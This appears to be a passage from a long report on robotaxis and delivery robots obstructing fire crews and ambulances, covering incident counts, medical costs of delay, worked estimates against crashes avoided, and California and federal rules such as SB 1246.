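| Sep 2025 | Hollywood | Serve | Blocked a fire truck at a crossing | Not known | About 5 seconds' delay | The Autopian |
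| 23 Jan 2026 | Hollywood | Coco | Collided with an ambulance | Not known | Patient needed a second ambulance | CBS News |
| Early 2026 | Jersey City | Avride, apparently | Entered a fire scene | Software, apparently | Crew stopped work and moved a ladder and hose | 1st Responder News |
| Apr 2026 | Hollywood | Serve, apparently | Two robots stopped beside paramedics | Not known | None recorded | Landymore |
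| Jun 2026 | Chandler | DoorDash | Approached a SWAT operation | Not known | Police had to call a technician | KYMA |

Hollywood's share of the cases may reflect who films there more than how its robots behave. The videos from 2022 and April 2026 both came from Film the Police LA, an account run by William Gude. Researchers also depend on such clips. *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users*, for example, is a study of videos that people had posted online. No Starship robot appears in the table, possibly because Starship's robots cause less trouble or because nobody has filmed them causing it.

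Better records probably exist. MuckRock's *Serve delivery robot reports (Los Angeles Police Department)* reproduces a public records request for any incident reports since August 2022 about Serve's robots. The companies also have their own recordings. Serve examined its data after the 2022 incident, and in 2023 it gave footage from one of its robots to Los Angeles police, as 404 Media reported.

### Pedestrians in law

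Pennsylvania classifies delivery robots as "pedestrians" (Kingson, 2021, *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*). Gorman says New Jersey law has the same effect because of the robots' size and their speed of less than 5 to 7 miles an hour. This classification settles where a robot may travel, but it is poorly suited to emergencies because a robot may not understand a shouted instruction as a human pedestrian would.

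Classing robots as pedestrians could also leave them outside a state's rules for driverless cars. A rule like California's 30-second limit for answering first responders would then cover a robotaxi at the kerb but not the robot next to it on the pavement. In both cases, firefighters need to reach somebody who can move the machine. A city could fill this gap by requiring every robot to carry a phone number that its company must answer quickly.

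Serve's co-founder, MJ Burk Chun, gives the robots a lower status than Pennsylvania does. "Robots don't have rights to be on sidewalks, people do," she told Fortune (2025). A company that applied this literally would have its robots give way to anyone working at an emergency, regardless of the robots' legal status.

Cities control the robots mainly by deciding whether and where they may operate. Chicago's council approved a pilot programme in 2022, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. Landymore reported that one of the city's wards has since banned the robots after residents voted overwhelmingly against them. A ban keeps robots away from fires, but it also stops deliveries that would have caused no problems.

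Britain has no national rules for delivery robots. In June 2026, the walking charity Living Streets (2026) complained to the government that robots were already operating in Sheffield, Leeds, Bristol and other places although UK law does not define them. The charity said at least one local authority had received no notice beforehand.

The companies could do a lot without new laws. Starship told the UK Parliament that it maps where its robots may go and can close a route that causes problems. Kashani suggested after the 2022 incident that police could send Serve information about their operations so that its robots could avoid them. Combining these measures would create an emergency geofence for pavements. After crashes at Chicago bus shelters, Serve also made its robots slow down there, and it could presumably make them wait well back from fire station doors.

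### Where a robot should stop

Stopping is a better default for a slow robot on a wide pavement than for a car in a traffic lane, because most people can get past the robot. Stopping is also usually right at a working fire, where Gorman warns that a wandering robot could trip firefighters carrying heavy gear. But a robot that stops in the way of a hose or ladder is also a problem.

On a pedestrian crossing, however, a robot that detects a siren should move to the nearer kerb almost immediately, provided that this doesn't take it across the fire engine's path. With the invented figures used earlier for an active scene, a robotaxi should wait up to two minutes for help before trying to move. If a collision with a robot does a hundredth as much harm and the other figures stay the same, that limit falls to 1.2 seconds.

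Robots can also obstruct responders in narrow places. If a robot 60 centimetres wide stops on a pavement 1.5 metres wide, the remaining 90 centimetres is enough for a stretcher about 60 centimetres wide, but not for a paramedic walking beside it. On a kerb ramp 1.2 metres wide, the stretcher would have no room to spare, and in an ordinary doorway it wouldn't fit past the robot. Kingson reported that a trial in Pittsburgh paused after a robot partly blocked a kerb ramp.

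A robot that stops suddenly can also cause a collision. On 12 September 2025, a Serve robot in West Hollywood repeatedly got in the way of Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy and was riding a mobility scooter. When he sped up to pass it, the robot stopped suddenly and he hit it. According to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), Serve described a full stop as the robot's "fail-safe state" but admitted that software meant to give way to pedestrians had impeded him. A robot could similarly obstruct a wheelchair user leaving a burning building.

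People can move at least some of these robots by hand. In December 2025, someone flipped three Serve robots in Chicago, according to city records cited by the Chicago Tribune (2026). But a security guard in Los Angeles told The Korea Daily that he hesitated to touch a robot stuck on a tree root because he might be liable if it malfunctioned. Firefighters may have similar doubts. Gorman advises them to check for battery hazards before moving a robot. At an armed stand-off, approaching the robot may be too dangerous.

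Dot would be hard to move if its brakes lock the wheels, because dragging it across dry concrete takes roughly the force needed to lift 111 kilograms. When the wheels roll freely on level ground, moving it takes only about the force needed to lift 3 kilograms. A brake release handle that any firefighter could find and pull would let one person roll the robot away, though on a steep street that person would have to keep hold of it.

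## How often it happens and what a delay costs

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how often robotaxis delay emergency crews. Cities mostly count complaints and the federal government counts crashes, while the companies keep the most useful records confidential.

### What the cities count

Not all of the 55 reports that San Francisco's fire crews had written by August 2023 describe delays. On 12 June 2023, for example, an engine was backing up near Lincoln Way when a Cruise car drove straight at the officer guiding it, who had to get out of the way. This was a dangerous near miss, but the car did not block the engine. The recorded times also need to be interpreted with care. Mission Local reported that on 28 July a firefighter put a cone on a Cruise car's bonnet to keep it still and refused to remove it until someone from the company arrived. The car therefore stayed longer than it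 had to.

The city had counted almost 600 incidents of every kind since driverless service began, which Nicholson and colleagues called "likely a fraction" of the true number. For 2023, the city drew on emergency calls, staff reports, news stories and social media (SFCTA, 2023). In July 2026, Mariano Elias of the fire department told ABC7 San Francisco that the department had 31 internal documents about driverless cars. A deputy chief collects them and raises them with the companies. Elias gave no start date, so the 31 can't be compared with the earlier 55.

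Austin staff compile their incident log from 311 calls and reports from other city departments. They don't validate the reports, and they leave out incidents that appear only on social media, according to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles*. By December 2024 the log held 73 complaints, 31 of them from police and fire officials, according to Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024). Cruise accounted for 53 of the 73 and Waymo for 19.

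Between July 2024 and early March 2026, Austin received complaints about 172 Waymo incidents and classed about a third as safety issues, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026). Complaints about Waymo had therefore risen from roughly one a month before December 2024 to about ten a month afterwards. Waymo opened its service to Uber's riders in Austin in 2025, so much of the rise probably came from more cars on the road. By about May, the city's log had only 31 incidents for 2026, or six or seven a month for all companies, according to the Dallas Observer (2026). The cars may have improved, or people may have become less likely to report incidents.

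CNN has since collected hundreds of Waymo incidents from government records, lawsuits and videos, but these too include flooded streets and injured pets as well as blocked ambulances. SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026), which summarises the investigation, also describes welfare checks that take up responders' time but aren't included in any of the obstruction counts. Waymo's staff request these checks when passengers don't get out, and responders sometimes find someone drunk and asleep in the back. Waymo said it had cut its emergency calls about passengers by more than half.

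### Stoppage events and the federal crash order

Until recently, robotaxi companies had to tell California's Public Utilities Commission when they picked up a passenger more than 18 inches from the kerb, but didn't have to give details of a car stuck in the road. The commission has since added a reporting category for stuck cars, the stoppage event, which is a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car can't proceed without outside help, such as an answer from a remote assistant.

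Waymo has released only one substantial figure, the 1,593 stops during the December 2025 blackout. It released that figure voluntarily and said it still considers the stoppage data in its quarterly reports confidential. Waymo also argues that nobody can be sure a car needed the help it got unless an expert reviews the stop. That is a reasonable objection to counting every stop as a failure, but a weak reason to keep the times and places secret. SFMTA has asked the commission to reject the confidentiality claims so that cities can check whether stops cluster near fire stations or hospitals.

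Even full disclosure would miss many of the cases that matter to emergency crews. The Cruise car that blocked Truck 5's ladder in 2023 delayed it by 30 seconds, and the Waymo that blocked a chief that March moved after about a minute. Neither incident would have counted, and neither would a car driving over a hose without stopping.

Federal data are even less complete. NHTSA's standing general order, issued in 2021, requires companies to report crashes, so a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching anything usually isn't recorded there, according to The Verge Today.

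In San Francisco in December 2025, a fire engine crossing a junction with its siren on collided with a Waymo stopped at a red light. Nobody was reported hurt, but the collision has its own federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The same month, a Waymo delayed an ambulance in the city by 40 minutes during the blackout, and NHTSA's reporting order did not require anyone to report the delay. The extra data that Pelosi and Mullin requested in 2023 would have covered lane blockages, vehicle retrievals and interference with emergency crews, according to Rep. Kevin Mullin's office (2023).

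### Why the counts mislead

Complaints about a fleet can increase even as each trip becomes less likely to produce one. In the last quarter of 2025, people requested 3.9 million Waymo trips in California, 40 per cent more than in the previous quarter, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*. The complaint rate fell from about 15 to 13 per 100,000 completed trips. Multiplying the rates by the trips gives about 400 complaints in the earlier quarter and 480 in the later one, an increase of a fifth.

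San Francisco's count of obstructed emergency vehicles fell after 2023, but The Verge Today's *Driverless car chaos in SF is on the decline* attributed most of the drop to Cruise taking its cars off the road.

The most useful rate would be delays per encounter with an emergency crew. Waymo told CNN that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is surely true, but most rides never encounter an emergency crew, so a per-ride rate makes almost any failure look rare. San Francisco's fire department handles about 507 calls on an average day. If it was equally busy in 2023, its roughly 50 reports from that year work out to about one for every 2,200 calls. This figure doesn't measure how often robotaxis fail either, because most of those calls had no robotaxi nearby.

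Cruise counted more than 168,000 interactions with emergency vehicles in seven months, or nearly 800 a day, which is more than the fire department's total daily calls. Several cars may have met the same engine, and police cars presumably counted too, but Cruise must still have defined "interaction" loosely. A more useful count would include only encounters in which the car had to do something, and would add up the seconds the crew lost. Waymo hasn't published such a figure, though it could probably produce one because its cars record their surroundings.

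There seems to be no comparable figure for human drivers. San Francisco introduced a form for reporting incidents with driverless cars in 2023, while a crew stuck behind a double-parked van would rarely write a report. Traffic tickets are a poor substitute because a crew on its way to a fire can't stop to have one issued. Even the first case in the fire department's file, on 17th Street in 2022, began with a human driver who had left a rubbish truck in the road, but the file counts only the Cruise car that blocked the remaining gap.

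Human drivers may well get in the way more often per mile than robotaxis, but most of them can follow a shouted instruction. A few very long delays can matter more than many short ones. If nine cars each hold up an ambulance for one minute and a tenth holds one up for 40 minutes, the average delay is nearly five minutes. Researchers could settle the comparison between human drivers and robotaxis by taking a random sample of journeys recorded by cameras on fire engines and measuring how many seconds each kind of car delayed the crew.

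### What a minute costs

Cardiac arrest is the emergency in which a minute matters most. Larsen, Eisenberg and colleagues (1993), in *Predicting Survival from Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, studied 1,667 patients in King County, Washington. All had heart disease and ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that an electric shock can often correct. The team fitted this equation to their survival:

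survival (%) = 67 − 2.3*c* − 1.1*d* − 2.1*a*

where *c* is the number of minutes from collapse to chest compressions, *d* to the first shock and *a* to advanced care such as drugs and a breathing tube. With no treatment at all, survival falls by the sum of the three, 5.5 percentage points a minute. If a bystander is already doing compressions, a late ambulance delays only the shock and the advanced care, and each minute costs 3.2 points.

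Those patients had unusually good prospects. Pell, Sirel and colleagues (2001) studied a broader group in Scotland in *Effect of Reducing Ambulance Response Times on Deaths from Out of Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. Of the 10,554 patients, 6 per cent survived. They estimated that reaching 90 per cent of patients within 8 minutes would raise survival to 8 per cent, and that a 5-minute standard would raise it to 10 or 11 per cent. Survival would therefore rise by at most about one percentage point for each minute taken off the standard. The tighter standard would get an ambulance to the typical patient less than three minutes sooner, so each minute actually saved probably raises survival by somewhat more.

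Both studies are observational, and ambulances may reach some patients late for reasons that also affect survival, such as a remote address. *Delays in Emergency Care and Mortality during Major U.S. Marathons* (Jena, Mann and colleagues, 2017) uses a better comparison, because marathons close roads on dates unrelated to patients' health. It compares older patients admitted with a heart attack or cardiac arrest on race days with similar patients admitted on nearby dates. Thirty-day mortality was 28.2 per cent on race days and 24.9 per cent on the other dates, and morning ambulance journeys to hospital took 4.4 minutes longer on race days. If the longer journeys explained the whole difference, each extra minute raised mortality by about 0.75 percentage points. Some patients made their own way to hospital and may have been delayed longer, which would lower that figure.

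The evidence that delay harms people with major injuries is weaker. Newgard, Schmicker and colleagues (2010), in *Emergency Medical Services Intervals and Survival in Trauma*, followed 3,656 badly injured patients in North America, 22 per cent of whom died. They found no link between survival and how long any stage of the ambulance call took. One possible reason is that crews hurry most with the patients who are closest to death, which could hide the harm done by delay. Someone bleeding heavily can't wait indefinitely, but the study doesn't support assuming a fixed harm per minute across all injuries.

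San Francisco cited no study for its claim that a fire can double in size in a minute, but the claim fits a standard engineering model in which a fire's heat output grows with the square of its age. Output therefore doubles each time the fire's age increases by 41 per cent. A fire that is 145 seconds old would double in the next minute, while one that is ten minutes old would take just over four minutes.

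*Analysis of Changing Residential Fire Dynamics* (Kerber, 2012) describes experiments that burned pairs of living rooms, one with modern furniture and one with older furniture. The modern rooms reached flashover, when nearly everything in a room ignites at once, in under five minutes, while the older ones took at least 29 minutes. A fire engine will often arrive after flashover in a modern room, and a minute's delay then gives the fire more time to spread to other rooms. The experiments don't give a number of deaths per minute of delay, because that depends on who is still inside.

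### A worked estimate

Suppose, using invented figures, that robotaxis cause 100 delays of two minutes each, that 2 per cent of the patients are in cardiac arrest, and that their chance of survival falls by 7 percentage points a minute. Two patients would each lose 14 points, which gives 0.28 expected deaths. The next table replaces the 7 with figures based on the research and varies the other inputs, which are still invented.

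| Case | Points lost per minute | Expected deaths per 100 delays |
|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 7 | 0.28 |
| King County, no treatment before the crew arrives | 5.5 | 0.22 |
| King County, bystander already doing compressions | 3.2 | 0.13 |
| Scotland, rounded | 1 | 0.04 |
| King County, no treatment, 1% in cardiac arrest | 5.5 | 0.11 |
| King County, no treatment, half the delays don't hold up the first crew | 5.5 | 0.11 |
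| King County, no treatment, delays of eight minutes | 5.5 | 0.88 |

The choice of study alone changes the estimated harm from a delay more than fivefold. The harm also depends heavily on whether the blocked vehicle would have been the first to arrive. At the Chinatown fire during the blackout, the Waymo delayed only a later unit. *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* (Natario, 2026) reports that responders reached the Austin shooting in 57 seconds.

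The method doesn't work for very long delays, because a patient can't lose more than their initial chance of survival. At 5.5 percentage points a minute, even King County's initial chance of 67 per cent would fall to zero after about 12 minutes. The estimate also covers only cardiac arrest, so it leaves out anyone harmed because a ladder arrived late or a crew was late reaching a stroke patient.

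### Setting delays against crashes avoided

Waymo says its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, Rivers reported. The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, which compared 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same four cities. Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026).

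The institute had only 64 Waymo crashes that were serious enough to report to police and happened in driverless mode. The crash rate was 35 per cent lower than human drivers' in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. These two cities have the best-known obstructions, so the average for all four may overstate Waymo's safety advantage where fire crews complain most. However, roughly half of all crashes are never reported to police, and most of those missing from the comparison must involve human drivers, which would make Waymo's real advantage larger.

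Crashes and delays can be roughly compared by the number of deaths each causes or prevents. In February 2026, Waymo had about 3,000 cars driving about four million miles a week, or 208 million a year. NHTSA counted about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2023, so human drivers would cause about 2.6 deaths over the same distance. If Waymo's 81 per cent lower rate of injury crashes also applied to deaths, its cars would avoid 2.1 deaths a year. Deaths are too rare for anyone to have confirmed this yet.

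San Francisco had about 50 reports of driverless cars obstructing emergency responders in a little over seven months of 2023, or 83 a year. If about 500 driverless cars were in the city then, which is a guess, 3,000 cars behaving the same way would generate about 500 reports a year. If each report meant a two-minute delay and 2 per cent of the patients were in cardiac arrest, the expected number of deaths would be 1.1 a year using King County's figure, a 5.5-percentage-point drop in survival per minute of delay, and 0.2 using Scotland's figure of 1 point.

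On these figures, preventing crashes saves two to ten times as many lives as the delays take, a smaller net benefit than Waymo's crash statistics alone might suggest. Counting all of the 2023 reports as delays exaggerates the harm, because many described near misses or damaged hoses. But crews left many cases unreported, and if they reported only one delay in five, the higher estimate would rise to 5.5 deaths, more than the number of lives saved.

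Empty driving weakens the case for robotaxis further. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without passengers, and an empty mile doesn't replace a mile that a passenger would have driven. If the 208 million miles replaced only 104 million by private car, human drivers would have caused 1.3 deaths and Waymo's cars about 0.5, a saving of 0.8. Waymo compares better if its passengers would otherwise have taken taxis, which also drive empty between fares. Road deaths per mile are probably lower on city streets than the national average, which would also shrink the saving.

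Adding more driverless cars doesn't much change the balance between crashes avoided and ordinary delays, since both grow roughly with mileage. During blackouts, though, delays can grow much faster than the fleet, and an average taken over ordinary months leaves out most of that risk.

The claim that fewer crashes make up for the obstructions is plausible but unproven, and it mainly addresses whether robotaxis should be on the road at all. If the 3,000 cars prevent 2.1 deaths a year, taking them all off the road for a month would lead to about 0.17 more deaths on average, and the pause would have to achieve enough to justify that.

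The usual reply is that a benefit in one place doesn't excuse a harm that the company could fix in another. This is convincing wherever the fix wouldn't make crashes more likely. Marking fire station exits on a map, or releasing a car to a police officer before asking for a badge number, wouldn't make a Waymo any more likely to hit a pedestrian. The people harmed by the delays are also often different from those who benefit, since someone waiting for an ambulance may never have taken a robotaxi.

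The reply is weaker when the fix is software that moves the car more readily, because that can injure people, as the Cruise dragging case showed. The company then has to weigh the lives at risk from delays against those at risk from moving the car, and it needs good data on both delays and crashes. The data on delays are much worse than the crash data, and Eric Teoh, who led the insurance institute's study, said that even the present crash data aren't "good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

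## Rules, penalties and recalls

When a robotaxi delays an ambulance, the city can complain to the company, log the incident and write to a regulator. Cities in California and Texas can't take the car off the road, because the state decides who may operate there. In California, two agencies share that decision. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits to test and deploy driverless cars, and a company needs those permits before the Public Utilities Commission will let it charge for rides. At the federal level, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate defects, order recalls and set vehicle safety standards, but it doesn't license robotaxi services.

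This arrangement makes it easy for each body to approve its own part. On 14 August 2026, five weeks after NHTSA warned the industry about emergency scenes, the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). The plan addressed the safety of people inside the cars and covered a larger service area and a new vehicle, the Ojai, both of which the DMV had already approved.

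### The federal letter of July 2026

In the letter of 8 July, NHTSA (2026) told developers that failing to detect emergency scenes and respond properly "represents a functional insufficiency". Safety engineers use this term for a system that works as designed when the design isn't good enough for the situation, such as a car whose working cameras and software treat a fire hose as a bump in the road. A broken camera would be a malfunction instead. By using the term and denying that emergency scenes are edge cases, Morrison rejected in advance the excuses that nothing had broken and that nobody could have expected the situation.

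The letter had little legal force. NHTSA did not name the companies that received it or identify any specific incident, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, adds that the letter set no performance standard. Morrison threatened to use the agency's enforcement powers against developers who failed to act, but Axios reported that NHTSA had not opened a safety investigation, which it often does for similar concerns.

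One possible reason is that American vehicle safety law mainly covers the risk of crashes and crash injuries. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance can harm a patient without crashing, so it's unclear whether NHTSA could force a recall over it. Waymo's recalls over school buses, construction zones and officers' hand signals all involved a risk of collision. But NHTSA has not given this explanation, and Morrison may have thought a public letter would work faster.

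NHTSA had promised to schedule meetings with developers by the end of July. About a week after the letter, Morrison said the meetings would take place in the coming weeks, according to Bloomberg News' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026). He pointed out that crews arriving at an emergency are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off". Neither NHTSA nor the companies seem to have published what came of the meetings, so the public has no list of promised fixes to check the companies' progress against.

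The agency was easing other rules at the same time. In June it had proposed no longer requiring manual brake pedals in driverless vehicles. On 30 July it exempted Zoox from some vehicle standards so the company could deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The same announcement included a three-year, $5 million project to develop performance standards and a request for comments on new safety guidance that will cover emergency responders and remote assistance. NHTSA last updated its guidance in 2017.

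Morrison had earlier told the industry that public safety requires "a cop on the beat". An agency can sensibly remove a pointless rule about mirrors while demanding better behaviour around fire engines. The timing is more worrying, because Zoox can deploy now, while Morrison hopes to finish the new standards before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Up to 5,000 more vehicles that police officers cannot drive out of the way could be on the road before any federal standard covers how they behave at a fire.

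Representative Mullin's bill would give NHTSA two years to set minimum standards for how driverless vehicles support emergency crews, with civil penalties for companies that don't comply. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress on 22 July for a pilot programme that could override state laws, Fischer reports. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February, would override state and local rules on driverless vehicles generally. If Congress passed that act without Mullin's bill, California's emergency rules could lapse before federal rules replaced them.

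### Notices of noncompliance

Until July 2026, California police could not write a ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law, because there was no driver to cite. A 2024 law, AB 1777, and DMV rules adopted on 28 April 2026 created the notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance for these cases. An officer who sees an alleged violation can issue the notice to the company and may tell the car's remote operator that it is coming, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The DMV then reviews the incident, investigates if necessary and decides what the company must correct, a DMV spokesman told the Miami Herald.

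A notice carries no fine, and the law sets no specific financial penalty for a company that receives many of them, FOX 11 Los Angeles reported. Instead, the company's permit is at risk. That could be far more powerful than a traffic ticket, because one robotaxi's mistake may come from software that the whole fleet runs, and the department can demand a fix for every car. But the effect depends on the department acting on the notices it receives.

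Notices are also poorly suited to cases where a driverless car blocks a fire engine. Firefighters and paramedics are the people most often stuck behind the cars, but most of them can't issue a notice because they aren't peace officers. The violation may also be hard to establish. Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department told ABC7 San Francisco that engines have ended up "nose to nose" with a Waymo that had detected the siren and stopped. In that situation, an officer would have to argue that the car should have pulled over before stopping.

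The April rules also gave the DMV more penalties to choose from. It can now cut the number of cars in a particular area, restrict the hours, road types or weather conditions in which they operate, or require a human in the vehicle. It can lift a restriction once the company submits data showing it has fixed the problem. The DMV no longer has to negotiate a cut like the one Cruise accepted in 2023, and could, for example, limit the number of robotaxis near fire stations that they repeatedly block.

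To use those powers well, the DMV needs to know where the cars get stuck. Companies now have to report vehicle immobilisations, system failures and miles driven, as well as crashes, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). This is a big improvement on learning about stuck cars from social media. If the DMV published the time and place of each immobilisation, fire departments could check them against their own records of delayed crews.

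### San Francisco's proposed fee

San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan wants companies to pay when their cars cause a false emergency report or impede a response. In July 2026, the city attorney was drafting the legislation, and Chan's office hoped it would take effect that year. Chan described the charge as a cost recovery fee, which would normally cover only what the incident cost the city, though news reports called it a fine.

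A fee based on responders' lost staff time may be very small. If a blocked engine carries four firefighters who each cost the city $100 an hour, a ten-minute delay costs about $67. That figure excludes the harm to whoever was waiting for the engine. The fee might still be useful because the city would have to record each delay carefully enough to send a bill.

Mayor Daniel Lurie told ABC7 that the companies "need to do better", but that the city had seen improvements over the last couple of years. He said he was working with the fire chief and the Department of Emergency Management to make sure they got what they needed from the companies. He didn't say whether he supported the fee.

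### SB 1246, as drafted and as signed

California's governor signed a stronger measure, SB 1246, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. State senator Dave Cortese's original bill was much tougher, and descriptions of the earlier versions are easy to mistake for the law. The table compares the March version in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), the May version that the Assembly committee analysed, and the signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces.

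| Subject | March version | May version | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote staff per robotaxi | At least 1 to 3 | At least 1 to 5 | No ratio |
| When a technician must arrive | Within 10 minutes | Within a maximum set by the DMV | DMV guidelines on reasonable times |
| Who must be in the United States | All remote staff and technicians | All remote staff and technicians | Remote drivers only |
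| Penalty for obstructing an emergency | $10,000, with no minimum time | $10,000, with no minimum time | Up to $10,000, after 30 minutes |
| Penalty for other obstructions | From $1,000 after 5 minutes | From $1,000 after 5 minutes | None based on duration |

From 2028, a company must immediately send a technician when it learns that one of its cars is obstructing traffic or emergency access, or when a first responder or dispatcher requests a technician. The technician must be able to drive or tow the car away. If a shared fault disables a large part of the fleet, the company must immediately tell local dispatchers where its cars are. During the December 2025 blackout, San Francisco's dispatchers had to learn the cars' locations through individual phone calls.

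The law requires enough remote staff to respond immediately whenever someone requests their help with a call or incident, rather than setting a ratio. The only exception is a wider phone network failure outside the company's control. Taken literally, this is stricter than a ratio on a day like the blackout and looser on an ordinary day, which seems sensible. But the law sets no fine for breaking this rule, so enforcement will fall mainly to the DMV, which can't renew or expand a permit unless the company certifies that it complies.

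The rule on location will change less than its supporters hoped because it applies only to remote drivers, whom the law defines separately from remote assistants. Waymo's staff in the Philippines are assistants, so they can stay there. In the law's findings, the legislature expressed concern about people abroad "providing remote input" to the cars, but the section that follows doesn't restrict where assistants work.

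If a vehicle has no manual controls, as with Zoox's, remote staff must be able to switch it off, move it as a responder directs, or put it in neutral so that the responder can push it. As in AB 1777, one of these options may be enough. A company might therefore comply by switching off a vehicle that is blocking a fire engine, but would then have to send a technician or tow truck if the vehicle could not be moved.

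Companies also have to send the DMV records of their response times every quarter, and the department will publish summaries for each company. These summaries may be the most useful part of the law. A city could compare how long Waymo and Zoox take to reach a blocked street, and the company with the slowest technicians would face pressure to explain the delays.

### The case for the law and the case against

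In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, written for the League of California Cities, Conklin (2026) argued that companies did not have to provide help at the scene when their cars caused an obstruction, which could leave local emergency staff to deal with it. A company saves money by employing fewer technicians, while fire crews and their patients bear the burden of waiting. A penalty shifts some of that burden to the company. California's firefighters' union federation also supported the bill.

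The service workers' union SEIU California sponsored the proposal, arguing that the blackout had shown both the companies' operations and the rules to be inadequate for the number of cars already on the road. The union also had an interest in jobs. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars. If all those cars were working, one assistant for every five cars would have required 600 assistants, and one for every three would have required 1,000. The union's argument still had support, since the assistants plainly could not keep up on the evening of the blackout, but 600 assistants would have had very little to do on most other days.

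The Assembly committee cited research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that people supervising driverless vehicles did best with five each. With three, they tended to micromanage and to mistake normal driving for a problem. This counts against the original ratio, but the participants were watching the vehicles continuously. Waymo's assistants wait for a help request from a car, so the study is weak evidence of how many assistants Waymo needs.

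The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association wanted legislators to wait because AB 1777's rules on answering calls within 30 seconds were about to take effect, and nobody yet knew how well they would work. Opponents also objected to the ten-minute limit for technicians, pointing to a stretch of Californian highway with more than 60 miles between exits. Driving 60 miles at 65 miles an hour takes about 55 minutes. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) argued more generally that the bill should set performance standards rather than prescribe methods.

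The industry was right about the ten-minute limit, and the Assembly committee agreed that such deadlines would set companies up to fail. A single 30-minute threshold for the whole state is harder to defend on those grounds. A company chooses where to station its technicians in San Francisco, and a car there shouldn't get as long as one in the desert. The law requires the DMV to consider location in its guidelines on arrival times, but the threshold for the fine is the same everywhere.

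A better argument for some delay before a fine is that if a company owed $10,000 the moment its car got in the way, its engineers would have a strong reason to make stopped cars move more readily. That can be dangerous, as it was when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in 2023. However, a company can shorten a blockage without making its software take more risks, by answering the phone quickly and letting a police officer drive the car. A five-minute threshold in cities would leave time for both.

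### Would the fine have reached the known cases?

The signed law's $10,000 penalty applies only when a car interferes with an emergency or police operation for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician. Almost none of the known cases would have met that condition, even if the law had been in force everywhere at the time.

| Case | Reported time | Past the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
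| Station 2, San Francisco, 7 June 2023 | More than 8 minutes | No |
| Redwood City grass fire, August 2025 | About 30 minutes | Probably not |
| Ambulance in the San Francisco blackout, December 2025 | At least 27 minutes after the first call | Possibly |
| Grant Avenue fire in the same blackout | At least 10 minutes on hold | Not known |
| Nueces Street, Austin, March 2026 | 2 to 3 minutes | No |
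| Guadalupe Street, Austin, March 2026 | Several minutes | Almost certainly not |
| Dallas gas explosion, May 2026 | About 3.5 minutes | No |

The ambulance incident during the blackout comes closest to qualifying for a fine. City staff first called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 p.m. and called again at 5:55. If the first call counted as a request for a technician, a fine would have been possible after 5:58. The city would still have had to sue, and the court could have considered that the power cut was beyond Waymo's control.

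The dispatcher's wait on hold in the Grant Avenue case shows a weakness in the wording. If the clock starts only when someone at the company hears the request, a slow hotline delays the fine. Time an officer spends trying to get remote staff to move the car doesn't count either, unless the officer has already asked for a technician. Crews in California would therefore benefit from asking for a technician at the start of every call and cancelling if they don't need one.

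A second penalty, of up to $5,000, applies when a company fails to send a technician immediately. It has no 30-minute threshold, so it could cover shorter blockages, but a company avoids it by sending someone, however long the journey takes. In Austin, the officer would have driven the car away before any technician arrived.

A 30-minute minimum is also far too long for the patients most at risk. Under the King County equation, the chance of surviving an untreated cardiac arrest falls to zero after about 12 minutes. The March version of the bill had no minimum time and would have covered every case in the table.

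The fines also look small, but their size matters less than how seldom they will apply. Waymo was selling about 500,000 rides a week in April 2026. Assuming an average fare of $20, it took in $10,000 roughly every ten minutes. Frequent fines could still have changed its behaviour. At the rough 2023 rate of complaints from San Francisco's fire crews, the 2,100 or so Waymos in the San Francisco area and Los Angeles would generate about 350 reports a year. A $10,000 fine for each would total $3.5 million, enough to employ 35 technicians at $100,000 each. With only one or two cases a year passing the threshold, a company would save money by paying the fines instead of hiring the technicians.

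### The freeway ban

The DMV's power over permits has had a much faster effect than any fine. Waymo suspended freeway rides in four metropolitan areas in May 2026 because its cars were having trouble in construction zones (SFist, 2026). Waymo's June recall followed 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May (Curry, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, 2026). The company began returning its cars to freeways on 29 July, starting in Phoenix (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026).

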